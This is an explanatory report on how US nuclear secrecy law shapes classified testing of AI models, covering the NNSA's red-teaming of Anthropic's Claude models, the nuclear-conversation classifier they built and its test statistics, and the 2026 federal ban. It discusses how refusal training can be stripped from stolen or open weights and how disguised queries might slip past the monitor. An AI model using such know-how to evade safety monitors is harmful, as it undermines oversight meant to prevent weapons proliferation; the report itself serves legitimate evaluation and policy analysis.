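# Classified nuclear and radiological testing of AI models: who can do it, who can check it, and how allies depend on the United States

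## Nuclear secrecy law and what it means for testing an AI model

Nuclear and radiological testing of AI models checks whether a model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, could help someone make a nuclear weapon or a radiological device (one that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion). Testers ask the model questions and judge whether its answers would help. Judging is difficult because testers have to know the right answers, and for many of the most important questions about nuclear weapons, US law restricts that knowledge to people with government clearance. Staff at an AI company may therefore be unable to tell whether their model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct.

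The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, is the organisation best placed to tell the difference. It began testing a model from the AI company Anthropic in April 2024. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reports that the company believes no leading AI model had been used in a top secret environment before. The testing was done in such an environment because of nuclear secrecy law, which dates from 1946.

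### Restricted Data

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act that year to move control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. As Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* (2002), the Act kept the rigid secrecy controls of the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs, and named the protected information Restricted Data. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, and that version, with amendments, is still in force. The Department of Energy runs the category for the whole government under its regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

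The definition of Restricted Data, which also appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It makes no exception for facts that come from a university or a garage. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies them or moves them to a related category. The main related category, misleadingly named Formerly Restricted Data, covers the military use of atomic weapons. These data are still classified, and under the Department of Energy's definition of *Formerly Restricted Data*, the limits on sending Restricted Data to other countries also apply to them.

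Most American secrets are in a separate category, national security information, which presidents protect by executive order. An official has to decide that this information needs protection and mark it. But if a new fact falls within the definition of Restricted Data, the Energy Department presumes it to be Restricted Data until the Department's Director of Classification makes a decision. Protection under an executive order can lapse on a set date, whereas Restricted Data never lapses, and under the U.S. Code the government releases only what people can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Someone who is refused national security information can appeal to an interagency panel, but the Energy Department makes the final decision on Restricted Data.

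In practice the category is narrower than "all data" suggests. Before classifying new information, the Director must find that its release could reasonably cause undue risk, and must consider whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help terrorists or a foreign weapons programme, and whether the public would benefit from having it. If significant doubt remains, the information stays unclassified. The Code of Federal Regulations also lists what is presumed classified and what is presumed unclassified. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed classified. Basic science, civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment) and general descriptions of production processes are presumed unclassified. A tester can therefore ask a model a good deal without touching classified information. But the presumption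 of classification begins roughly where general description gives way to working detail, which is also where a would-be weapon maker would gain most.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a fast-track rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), that would have given many of its regulations an expiry date, including the classification rules and the rules on private access to Restricted Data. Those rules would have lapsed after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended them. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the Department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments, but an identical proposal is still pending. Even if the regulations expired, the definition of Restricted Data would survive because it is in the Act.

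### "Born secret" and the Progressive case

Lawyers call this kind of information "born secret". *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains the doctrine for AI developers. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it or how, whereas most classified information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. On this view, a student who works out part of a weapon design from library books has created Restricted Data. In 1976 a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and according to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the result.

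The Department's regulation fits this doctrine imperfectly. It lets the Department classify information that private people generate without a government contract, but only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally makes the decision in writing. A public notice must follow, though it need not reveal any details. This could mean either that the information was secret all along and the decision only records the fact, or that it isn't secret until the decision is made. The statutory definition favours the first reading because it doesn't mention such a decision, but the regulation's wording fits the second better. The difference matters greatly to a company that doesn't know what its model has written, because under the first reading the output could already be secret.

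The case closest to this question is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had talked to scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print. The government sued, and in March the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts.

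The defendants argued that any diligent reader could find the same information. The government admitted that some of it was public but replied that the danger lay in setting out certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Warren largely agreed. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and he thought that even the public material had taken skill to recognise and assemble, because Morland had to ask the right questions or make the right educated guesses. Warren feared that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner by avoiding some approaches that don't work. He did not think it would let anyone build one at home, since that takes a large industry and capable scientists. AI testers now use the term "uplift" for an effect similar to speeding up such work, meaning the extra success a person has with a model's help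 compared with the tools already available. People use language models to do what Morland did with the public material, which is to pick out the relevant facts and put them together.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, citing new evidence. Someone had mistakenly declassified two government reports with authoritative information on the subject, and they had stood on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the injunction. Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and he dismissed several press articles on the same ideas as speculation, too vague to compare with Morland's accurate and detailed account. Under the current regulation, too, an unauthorised release does not by itself declassify anything. Developers train their models on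 large amounts of internet text, some of which may contain nuclear information that leaked or that an official released in error. Arguing that a model learned such information online would therefore be a poor defence.

The case is still a weak precedent, because it was a preliminary order from a trial court and no higher court ruled on it. According to *The Secret That Exploded* (Today in Civil Liberties History), the government eventually dropped the case, the article appeared in November 1979, and independent experts denied that it contained any secret. Such an order is also hard to justify under the Constitution. Judges presume that a prior restraint (an order that stops speech before publication) is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). Warren thought a detailed account of a hydrogen bomb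 met that test, but a half-correct paragraph from a chatbot might well not.

Zhang and Henderson are more confident of the government's position. They see a high chance that a court would treat nuclear information in a model's output as an unlawful communication of Restricted Data, even if the model had synthesised it from public sources. The Act does require that whoever communicates the data either intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Warren more or less inferred such reason to believe from the contents of the article. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could do the same with a developer, and more easily if the developer had publicly warned that its models might carry such risks. That is a plausible reading of one judge's reasoning, but it would penalise the companies that speak most openly about the danger.

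### Clearances, need to know and closed rooms

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. Restricted Data is Confidential if a leak could cause "undue risk" to the common defence and security, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

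The Energy Department grants two clearances of its own, Q and L. A Q clearance allows access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret. An L clearance requires a lighter background investigation and allows access to Restricted Data only up to Confidential, although its holder may also see information classified under executive order up to Secret. A Top Secret clearance from another agency requires an investigation about as thorough as the one for a Q, but it does not in itself entitle the holder to see the Energy Department's weapon-design information. Defense Department staff have a separate route to access under the Act. So a former intelligence officer on an AI company's security team who still holds a Top Secret clearance may be no more able to grade a model's nuclear answers than a colleague with no clearance.

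A clearance alone is not enough. Its holder must also have a "need to know", which limits access to the classified information that a particular task requires. A weapons scientist with a Q clearance cannot look through the answers to an AI test out of curiosity. The work must be done in government-approved rooms, usually without personal phones, and on approved computers with no connection to the public internet. Clearances go to US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, and a clearance from another government does not substitute for an American one. The Act permits exchanges with certain allies, Britain above all, under special agreements, and NATO has an agreement of its own. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so the engineer who knows a model best may not be allowed to take part in the classified testing.

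A company can apply to the Energy Department for a permit to use some Restricted Data, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 CFR 725.6*), these permits do not cover any Top Secret information or any information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.

People with access to Restricted Data also must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of such information when they come across it in public, because a knowledgeable comment can do more damage than the original text. A hundred speculative websites are of limited use until someone who knows points to the correct one. This rule has a large effect on testing, because a grader who marks a model's answers as right or wrong is giving more or less the same kind of confirmation.

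### Why radiological devices are different

Most of these rules do not apply to radiological devices. Such a device does not produce a nuclear explosion. It needs radioactive material, and hospitals, factories and research institutes use many suitable kinds that are not special nuclear material. Information about radiological devices will therefore often fall outside the definition of Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, basic physics, chemistry and medicine are presumed to be unclassified, as is information that solely concerns public health, worker safety or the environment. Officials are not allowed to use the Restricted Data label to delay the release of information that bears only on health and safety. Much of the useful information about radioactive contamination is in the textbooks hospitals use to train their staff.

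The line between nuclear and radiological information is somewhat blurred. Plutonium is special nuclear material whatever its intended use, and the Director of Classification must consider, among other things, whether information would help terrorists use such material in an attack. Some radiological information can also be classified under the executive order, such as weaknesses in the security of a particular storage site or what an intelligence agency knows about a group's plans. However, this information is about places and people, and it is secret only if an official decides to classify it.

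The difference matters a great deal to testers, because a radiation-safety specialist without a clearance can write a radiological question, look up the answer and grade the model's reply. The specialist may have good reason not to publish the results, but the Atomic Energy Act seldom prohibits it. When a company reports one finding for "nuclear and radiological" risk, the evidence on nuclear risk may therefore be very different from the evidence on radiological risk.

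### The five parts of a test

A capability test, a structured trial of what a model can do, has five parts: the questions, the reference answers, the graders who compare the model's output with those answers, the output itself, and the verdict the tester reports. Secrecy affects each part differently, as an invented example with no technical content can show. Suppose three published histories disagree about how American engineers solved a manufacturing problem in the weapons programme, and the true solution is still Restricted Data. The tester asks the model which history is right and why.

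The table gives the usual position of four people who might take an interest, assuming that the laboratory scientist has a Q clearance and a need to know.

| Part | Can it be classified? | Cleared US laboratory scientist | Uncleared US company employee | Allied official | Independent academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Sometimes, through their selection or combination | Sees all | Sees open ones | Sees open ones; others only under an agreement | Sees open ones |
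| Reference answers | Yes | Sees all | No access | No access without an agreement | No access |
| Graders | Their knowledge and notes, yes | Can grade | Can grade only against public sources | Can grade against public sources or national knowledge | Can grade only against public sources |
| Model output | Possibly; only a review can settle it | Sees all | Sees what the model writes on company computers | Sees output from tests that his or her own government runs | Sees output from his or her own tests |
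| Verdict | Depends on its detail | Helps to write it | Receives an unclassified version | Receives what Washington chooses to share | Reads what someone publishes |

The question could be classified even though all three histories are in the library and the academic could have written it. The regulation allows classification by association, where open facts become secret in combination, and by compilation, where a large number of open items gain enough value from their selection or arrangement to deserve protection. Two hundred such questions, written by someone who knows exactly where the public record is wrong, would give a reader a fairly good guide to what to investigate. If the Department classifies the list, the tester has to run the model on a classified computer, because typing the questions into the company's website would send them to uncleared people on unapproved machines.

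The reference answer may be very short, such as "the second book". Anyone may own and believe that book, but the confirmation that it is correct is secret. The answer key therefore deserves more protection than any of the texts it refers to. A larger library or better-read staff would not solve this problem for a company, because even if it collected every published account and ranked them by plausibility, it would still be guessing.

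People with official access to the answer must then do the grading. A company's own cleared employees may take part if the government agrees that they need to know, but they cannot share the answers with uncleared colleagues. Graders also have to do more than check whether the model named the second book. The model might name the right book for a bad reason, or name the wrong one but give advice that would save a weapons programme a year. Judging such answers takes experience of real weapons work, and experienced graders can disagree. The company will have trouble finding out whether they did, since their notes are likely to be classified too.

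The model's output may itself be Restricted Data. If the model replies only "the second book", it has a one-in-three chance of being right by luck, and its reply resembles the press speculation to which Judge Warren gave little weight. But if it also reconstructs the solution correctly and in detail, including a point that all three historians missed, the reply looks like new information within the definition of Restricted Data. An uncleared model would have produced it, perhaps on a rented server, in front of an uncleared employee. Anyone who generates material that might contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it might have until a trained reviewer has looked at it, and must have the Department review it before any public release. Where no existing guide covers the subject, the material must be protected at least as Secret, and the Director of Classification has up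 to 90 days to report a decision. Officials wrote this procedure for documents, which people produce one at a time, but a model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon.

The company cannot tell a lucky guess from a reconstruction. Only a cleared reader can, and any reaction from that reader reveals something. A request to restrict one particular answer strongly suggests that the answer is good. Running the test on a classified computer reduces this problem because everything stays there until someone has reviewed it, though this means harmless answers are held back too.

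Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves) may themselves be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. This would most affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can strip out. For a closed model behind a working filter, they think perhaps only the outputs would count as secret. The regulation gives them some support, since it defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. It is less clear that a file "contains" a fact merely because the model can work it out when asked. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect what people write with a model's help, but probably not the weights.

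The cleared tester can usually share a verdict of "no serious concern" outside the classified setting, because it reveals almost nothing. The tester usually can't share a score for each question, at least when outsiders know the questions and have seen the model's replies, because they could use the scores to infer the reference answers. In the example, a company that learned that "the first book" and "the third book" were both wrong could find the reference answer by elimination, and with enough rounds of testing it could recover much of a longer answer key in the same way. The tester therefore has a reason to keep the verdict vague, even when a company wants to fix its model and needs to know which answers raised concern.

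## The US nuclear agency's tests of Anthropic's models

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best documented case of a government testing an AI model against nuclear secrets, but nearly all the public record comes from the company. Anthropic has described how the testing began and how the agency later helped it build a filter for nuclear conversations. It has not published any finding about how much its Claude models could help someone make a nuclear weapon.

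### The first tests

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, dates the formal partnership to February 2024, but Anthropic wrote in an August 2025 post that it had partnered with the NNSA in April 2024. In a separate post about its work with the Energy Department's scientists, Anthropic dates the first evaluation in a Top Secret environment to April 2024, and Axios also reports that the tests started that month. Most likely the two sides made their agreement in February and began work in April.

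Claude 3 Sonnet was the first model tested. NNSA staff red-teamed it, meaning they acted as adversaries and tried to get harmful output from it. The Energy Department's national laboratories also took part. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. In the Top Secret environment, cleared staff could ask the model classified questions and judge its answers against what they knew.

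The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. At least part of the testing therefore took place after the public had access to the model. Results that arrive after release can improve the safeguards or inform decisions about the next model, but they come too late to inform the decision to release this one.

The record is less specific about later models. In early 2025 scientists from several national laboratories tried out Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the Energy Department's 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, but mainly to see whether it was useful for research tasks such as forming hypotheses and planning experiments. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude models and that the evaluations were continuing, but it didn't name the models.

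It is also unclear whether the NNSA tested what Claude knows or only whether it refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so red-teamers who use the ordinary commercial model mostly learn whether the refusals hold. To find out what the model knows, they would need a version without that training. Anthropic calls such versions "helpful-only" and uses them in its own tests on biological weapons. Axios said the pilot aimed to make sure that Claude wasn't sharing dangerous information, which sounds like a test of the refusals. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke of testing "AI's ability to generate outputs" that could pose nuclear or radiological risks, which is closer to a test of capability. A model that knows a great deal and refuses reliably would pass a test of refusals but might fail a test of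 capability, and its knowledge would become a problem if someone stole the weights and trained the refusals away.

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Axios wondered whether such partnerships would survive the change of president in January 2025. This one lasted at least until the end of that year, though a federal ban on the company followed in 2026.

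### The memorandum of October 2024

Six months after the tests began, President Biden made this kind of work a standing government task in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to lead voluntary unclassified testing of new models for most dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned it to the Department of Energy. The Department would lead testing for nuclear and radiological risk through the NNSA but only coordinate on chemical and biological threats, according to its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

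The NNSA had 120 days to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid and systematic testing. This was a weaker requirement than the one for the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, which had to develop its classified tests for cyber risk. The NNSA's facilities had to be able to run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified information about threats. The memorandum also called for an interface for human red-teamers and for technical and legal arrangements for bringing government, company-owned and open-weight models into the facilities quickly and securely.

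The other main item was a set of automated tests, which the NNSA was to update regularly. Red-teaming by weapons scientists is slow, and companies release new models every few months. An automated test can be rerun on each new model with little extra work, and the results are easier to compare. But its questions and grading standard must be written down, so the agency would have to compile and guard an answer key that expert red-teamers can keep in their heads.

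The White House also required the Department, by late April 2025, to complete an initial evaluation of a leading model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it at the right classification level. The 30 days began only when the NNSA received the model, so a company could release it first and deliver it later. Because classified testing was voluntary, the company could also choose not to deliver it at all. The agency was to test models as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model behaves) or other modifications that might improve their performance. In principle, testing modified models would show what someone might get out of a model after altering it, which a test of the commercial version alone cannot do.

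The first report to the President was due in July 2025, with another at least every year. It had to summarise each evaluation, assess whether the testing methods were good enough and recommend any corrective action, which could include steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The White House evidently thought a commercial model could reveal Restricted Data, a situation that the "born secret" doctrine makes awkward for developers. The Department also had to send its results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information, but the memorandum did not require anyone to publish them.

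President Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He signed the new memorandum on June 5, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Its published text does not instruct agencies to test commercial models for nuclear or radiological risk. The testing it does call for mostly concerns whether the AI that the government itself uses is reliable and secure. The Secretary of Energy's main tasks are to apply AI to national security missions and to help companies protect their most advanced technology. A classified annex was due within 90 days, by early September, and it might cover testing AI models for nuclear risk.

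The rescission probably affects the reporting of the tests more than the tests themselves. The NNSA does not need a presidential memorandum to examine a model that a company offers it, and it examined Claude for six months without one. The new memorandum also leaves each agency's legal authority unchanged. The rescission ended the deadlines, the duty to share results with the Commerce Department and the yearly report to the President. The second yearly report would have been due in July 2026, a few weeks after the rescission, so NSM-25 required only one before it ended. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page from before the rescission, states that the Department leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of advanced models through the NNSA. The published part of the new memorandum neither confirms nor withdraws that role.

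### What Anthropic reports about the tests

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. It says that Anthropic runs no internal tests in this area and that the NNSA evaluates the company's models. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the agency gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic says the results inform the safety measures it develops with the agency. It does not say that the NNSA tested Claude Opus 4.5 specifically, or that any such test was complete before the release.

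The paragraph describes two separate restrictions. The first, between the NNSA and Anthropic, protects the secret reference answers. The second is between Anthropic and the public, and secrecy law is a weaker explanation for it because a verdict alone reveals so little. Anthropic may have promised the NNSA to keep the verdict private, or the agency may fear that a series of verdicts would show which model first concerned it. If Anthropic published several favourable verdicts and then stopped, that would also be informative, which is a reasonable argument for never publishing any. But Anthropic gives no reason for withholding the verdict, and outsiders can't tell who decided to withhold it.

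The same document gives much more detail about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. Anthropic reports on biology under ten headings, most of which include a description of the test, a threshold and a score. In one trial, experts with doctorates had to write a plan for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, against 0.498 for those who had used the earlier Claude Opus 4. The plans written with Opus 4.5 still contained an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had decided in advance that fewer than 4.5 would be an important sign of growing capability. It also warns that the conditions of the trials differed, which may explain some of the improvement. Readers can use these details to judge how close the model was to a worrying level, but they can't learn from the document whether a threshold exists for nuclear weapons.

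This gap affects Anthropic's overall conclusions. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.5, its capability thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model would cross the higher threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross it, but added that the case was less clear than it would like. The evidence it published for that conclusion was about biology. It relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so for the nuclear part readers have to trust the NNSA's judgment and Anthropic's reading of it.

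Anthropic largely has to trust the NNSA. Before a release, one Anthropic team writes a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, a second team criticises the report, and the chief executive and another senior official then decide which safeguards the model needs. The second team can go back to the transcripts of biology tests and question the grading, but for nuclear weapons it presumably has the same high-level metrics as the rest of the company. Anthropic would therefore have little chance of noticing if the NNSA had chosen poor questions or failed to draw out the model's full capabilities.

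Anthropic's more recent summaries, for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, do not mention nuclear tests at all. These summaries, published on its Transparency Hub web page, report conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, autonomous AI research and the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend (Anthropic, 2026). The weapons thresholds are now called CB-1 and CB-2, without the letters for radiological and nuclear. The omission is weak evidence that anything has changed at the NNSA, since a summary can easily leave out a short paragraph that appears in the full system card. But someone who read only these two summaries would not learn that anyone had ever tested Claude for nuclear risk.

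### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

The only part of the partnership with published numbers is a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025, and compares it to an email spam filter. It is meant to distinguish users who seem to want help with a nuclear weapon from those asking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

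The NNSA began by red-teaming Claude and, after about a year, drew up a list of indicators that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's team. This is probably the cleverest part of the arrangement, because the agency only has to describe what a weapon-maker would be likely to ask about. If it instead told Anthropic that a reply from Claude was correct, it would be confirming a secret. The list still reveals something about what the NNSA considers important, and the agency may have left out indicators that would have revealed too much. If so, the classifier could miss questions whose significance only a cleared scientist would recognise.

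Anthropic's staff turned the list into a working classifier, then needed to check it. They couldn't show the NNSA real conversations without exposing their users, and the NNSA couldn't show them classified examples. They therefore made up conversations, generating several hundred artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, from examples the NNSA had supplied. A company spokesperson put the number at more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

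Each artificial prompt had an expected label, harmful or benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier based on the agency's comments and repeated the process. The NNSA's role was to judge which prompts should cause concern, which it could do without having to see users' conversations or share Restricted Data with Anthropic.

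In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so it labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes. Axios first reported that benign conversations had been labelled harmful, and later corrected this.

### How much the test figures prove

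Anthropic gives these rates without the numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but those numbers can be estimated. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the total was only slightly above 300, the rates fit 12 missed prompts out of roughly 230 harmful ones, which leaves about 80 to 90 benign prompts. The table shows one set of whole numbers that reproduces all of Anthropic's percentages. These numbers are inferred from the rates, and a larger test would also fit the rates.

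| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All prompts | 218 | 97 | 315 |

The classifier raised no false alarms on 85 benign prompts, which is a good result, but at the usual 95% level of confidence its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of all benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of 85 is (1 − *p*)^85, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/85), or about 3.5%. With 80 benign prompts the limit would be 3.7%, and with 90 it would be 3.3%. The classifier also missed 12 of 230 harmful prompts, so the true share that slips through could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

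A false-alarm rate of 3.5% would be a serious nuisance because so few people who talk about nuclear subjects want to build a bomb. In an invented example with 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and 20 harmful ones, the classifier would catch about 19 of the harmful ones. At a rate of 3.5%, it would also flag 3,500 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 180 would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag 100 harmless conversations, and about one flag in six would be correct. Reviewers could work with the second system much more easily, but Anthropic's test was too small to distinguish between the two rates. To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the company would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without any false alarms.

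All of this assumes that the artificial prompts resemble real conversations, and Anthropic concedes that they do so only in part. It describes the test data as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas real traffic was "more complex and surprising". When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged conversations about the news. A second step, in which another tool reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier's own false-alarm rate is therefore above zero, although Anthropic had suggested, based on the test, that legitimate educational, medical and research discussions would not be flagged. The company has not given a false-alarm rate for real traffic, with or without the second step.

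The same weakness may affect the detection rate, which is more worrying. People who want help with a weapon have every reason to present their questions as coursework or reactor engineering, and a test built from clear examples gives little evidence of whether the classifier would catch them. Anthropic offers one piece of evidence from real use: the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair test, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts, and its staff may have disguised their purpose less carefully than a real proliferator would.

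Anthropic refined and retested the classifier over several rounds. If it used the same prompts, or close variations on them, in each round, the final score would be too favourable because the classifier would have been refined to handle them. Developers usually avoid this by keeping some prompts aside until the final test. Anthropic does not say whether it did so, and it calls the results preliminary.

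When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was running on only a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to the company's other safeguards. The company describes its task as monitoring, which is different from blocking an answer before the user sees it, and the difference has some legal importance. Zhang and Henderson thought a working filter might keep a closed model's weights from counting as secret, but a monitor that covers part of the traffic does not reliably prevent anyone from retrieving nuclear information. Anthropic also offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading AI companies, so that others could build similar tools with the NNSA.

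### What the classifier leaves open about Claude

These figures describe the classifier, which judges whether a conversation looks like an attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon. They do not measure what Claude knows or whether its help would be any good. Anthropic could place the same classifier in front of a model that knows nothing about nuclear weapons, or one that could correct a weapons laboratory's mistakes, and it would recognise harmful requests about equally well. The 96% accuracy figure therefore does not mean that Claude is 96% safe, and it is not any kind of score from the NNSA's classified tests.

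The decision to build the classifier is slightly more informative. Anthropic and the NNSA built it after a year of red-teaming, which could mean that the agency had seen worrying answers. But a cautious company would do the same as a precaution, since it expects its next models to be more capable and a classifier takes time to develop. Anthropic's announcement slightly favors the second explanation, because it presents the classifier as a response to models becoming more capable and reports no alarming result. Anthropic does not publish the NNSA's findings, though, so the announcement would probably have read much the same after an alarming result.

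The figures also cover only part of the subject. Anthropic describes the harmful prompts as queries about nuclear weapons and does not mention radiological devices, although the NNSA evaluates Anthropic's models for both. Secrecy law would allow far more openness about radiological risk than about nuclear risk, and Anthropic could run radiological tests itself or hire a radiation-safety expert to run them. According to its 2025 system card, Anthropic runs no such tests internally, and its policy of not publishing results applies to both kinds of risk.

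## Two interruptions in 2026: the federal ban on Anthropic and the export order

The NNSA can test a commercial model only while the company supplies it and the government allows the agency to use it. In 2026 the US government twice cut off access to Anthropic's models. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, which put the NNSA's testing in doubt. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer.

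### The ban of February 2026

The February dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not over nuclear testing. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, about an hour before a Pentagon deadline, Trump directed "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to KIOS's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of military systems.

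Press accounts differ on how quickly the NNSA had to comply. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, report that most agencies had to stop immediately and that only the Pentagon had six months to phase the technology out. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic’s AI*, other agencies that used the company's products also had six months. The NNSA therefore had to stop either immediately or by late August.

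Hegseth also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The company replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Hegseth's broader ban could have disrupted nuclear testing even if the NNSA had wanted to continue, because the agency had relied on a cloud company to bring Claude into the Top Secret environment. Any such partner that also worked for the military would have had to choose between that work and Anthropic.

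The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting what the armed forces may lawfully do with technology they need, Military Times reports. Government lawyers added that Anthropic's restrictions could leave commanders unsure how they could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. Critics, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, replied that Congress had meant the designation for companies influenced by foreign adversaries. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether careful analysis or politics drove the decision. Neither side's public arguments depended on whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

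On March 6, a week after Trump's order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

A reviewer could reasonably have decided either way on whether the ban covered red-teaming. A red-teamer who types prompts into Claude is using it in the ordinary sense, and Trump had written that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. But a supply-chain rule exists to protect systems that the government depends on, and the government does not depend on a model in a test environment that scientists are checking for faults. The classifier work would have been easier to defend, since NNSA staff can draw up warning signs and check labelled examples without running Claude.

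### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. One law excludes a supplier from Pentagon contracts for military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, matters more for the NNSA because an interagency review could extend the exclusion to the civilian government, as Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

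Anthropic won the case on the narrower law. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked that designation on March 26, and Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found the designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). MeriTalk describes the California case as a challenge to "broader federal restrictions", which suggests it also covered Trump's order to civilian agencies. The law firm mentions only the designation, so it is unclear how much the ruling changed for the Energy Department.

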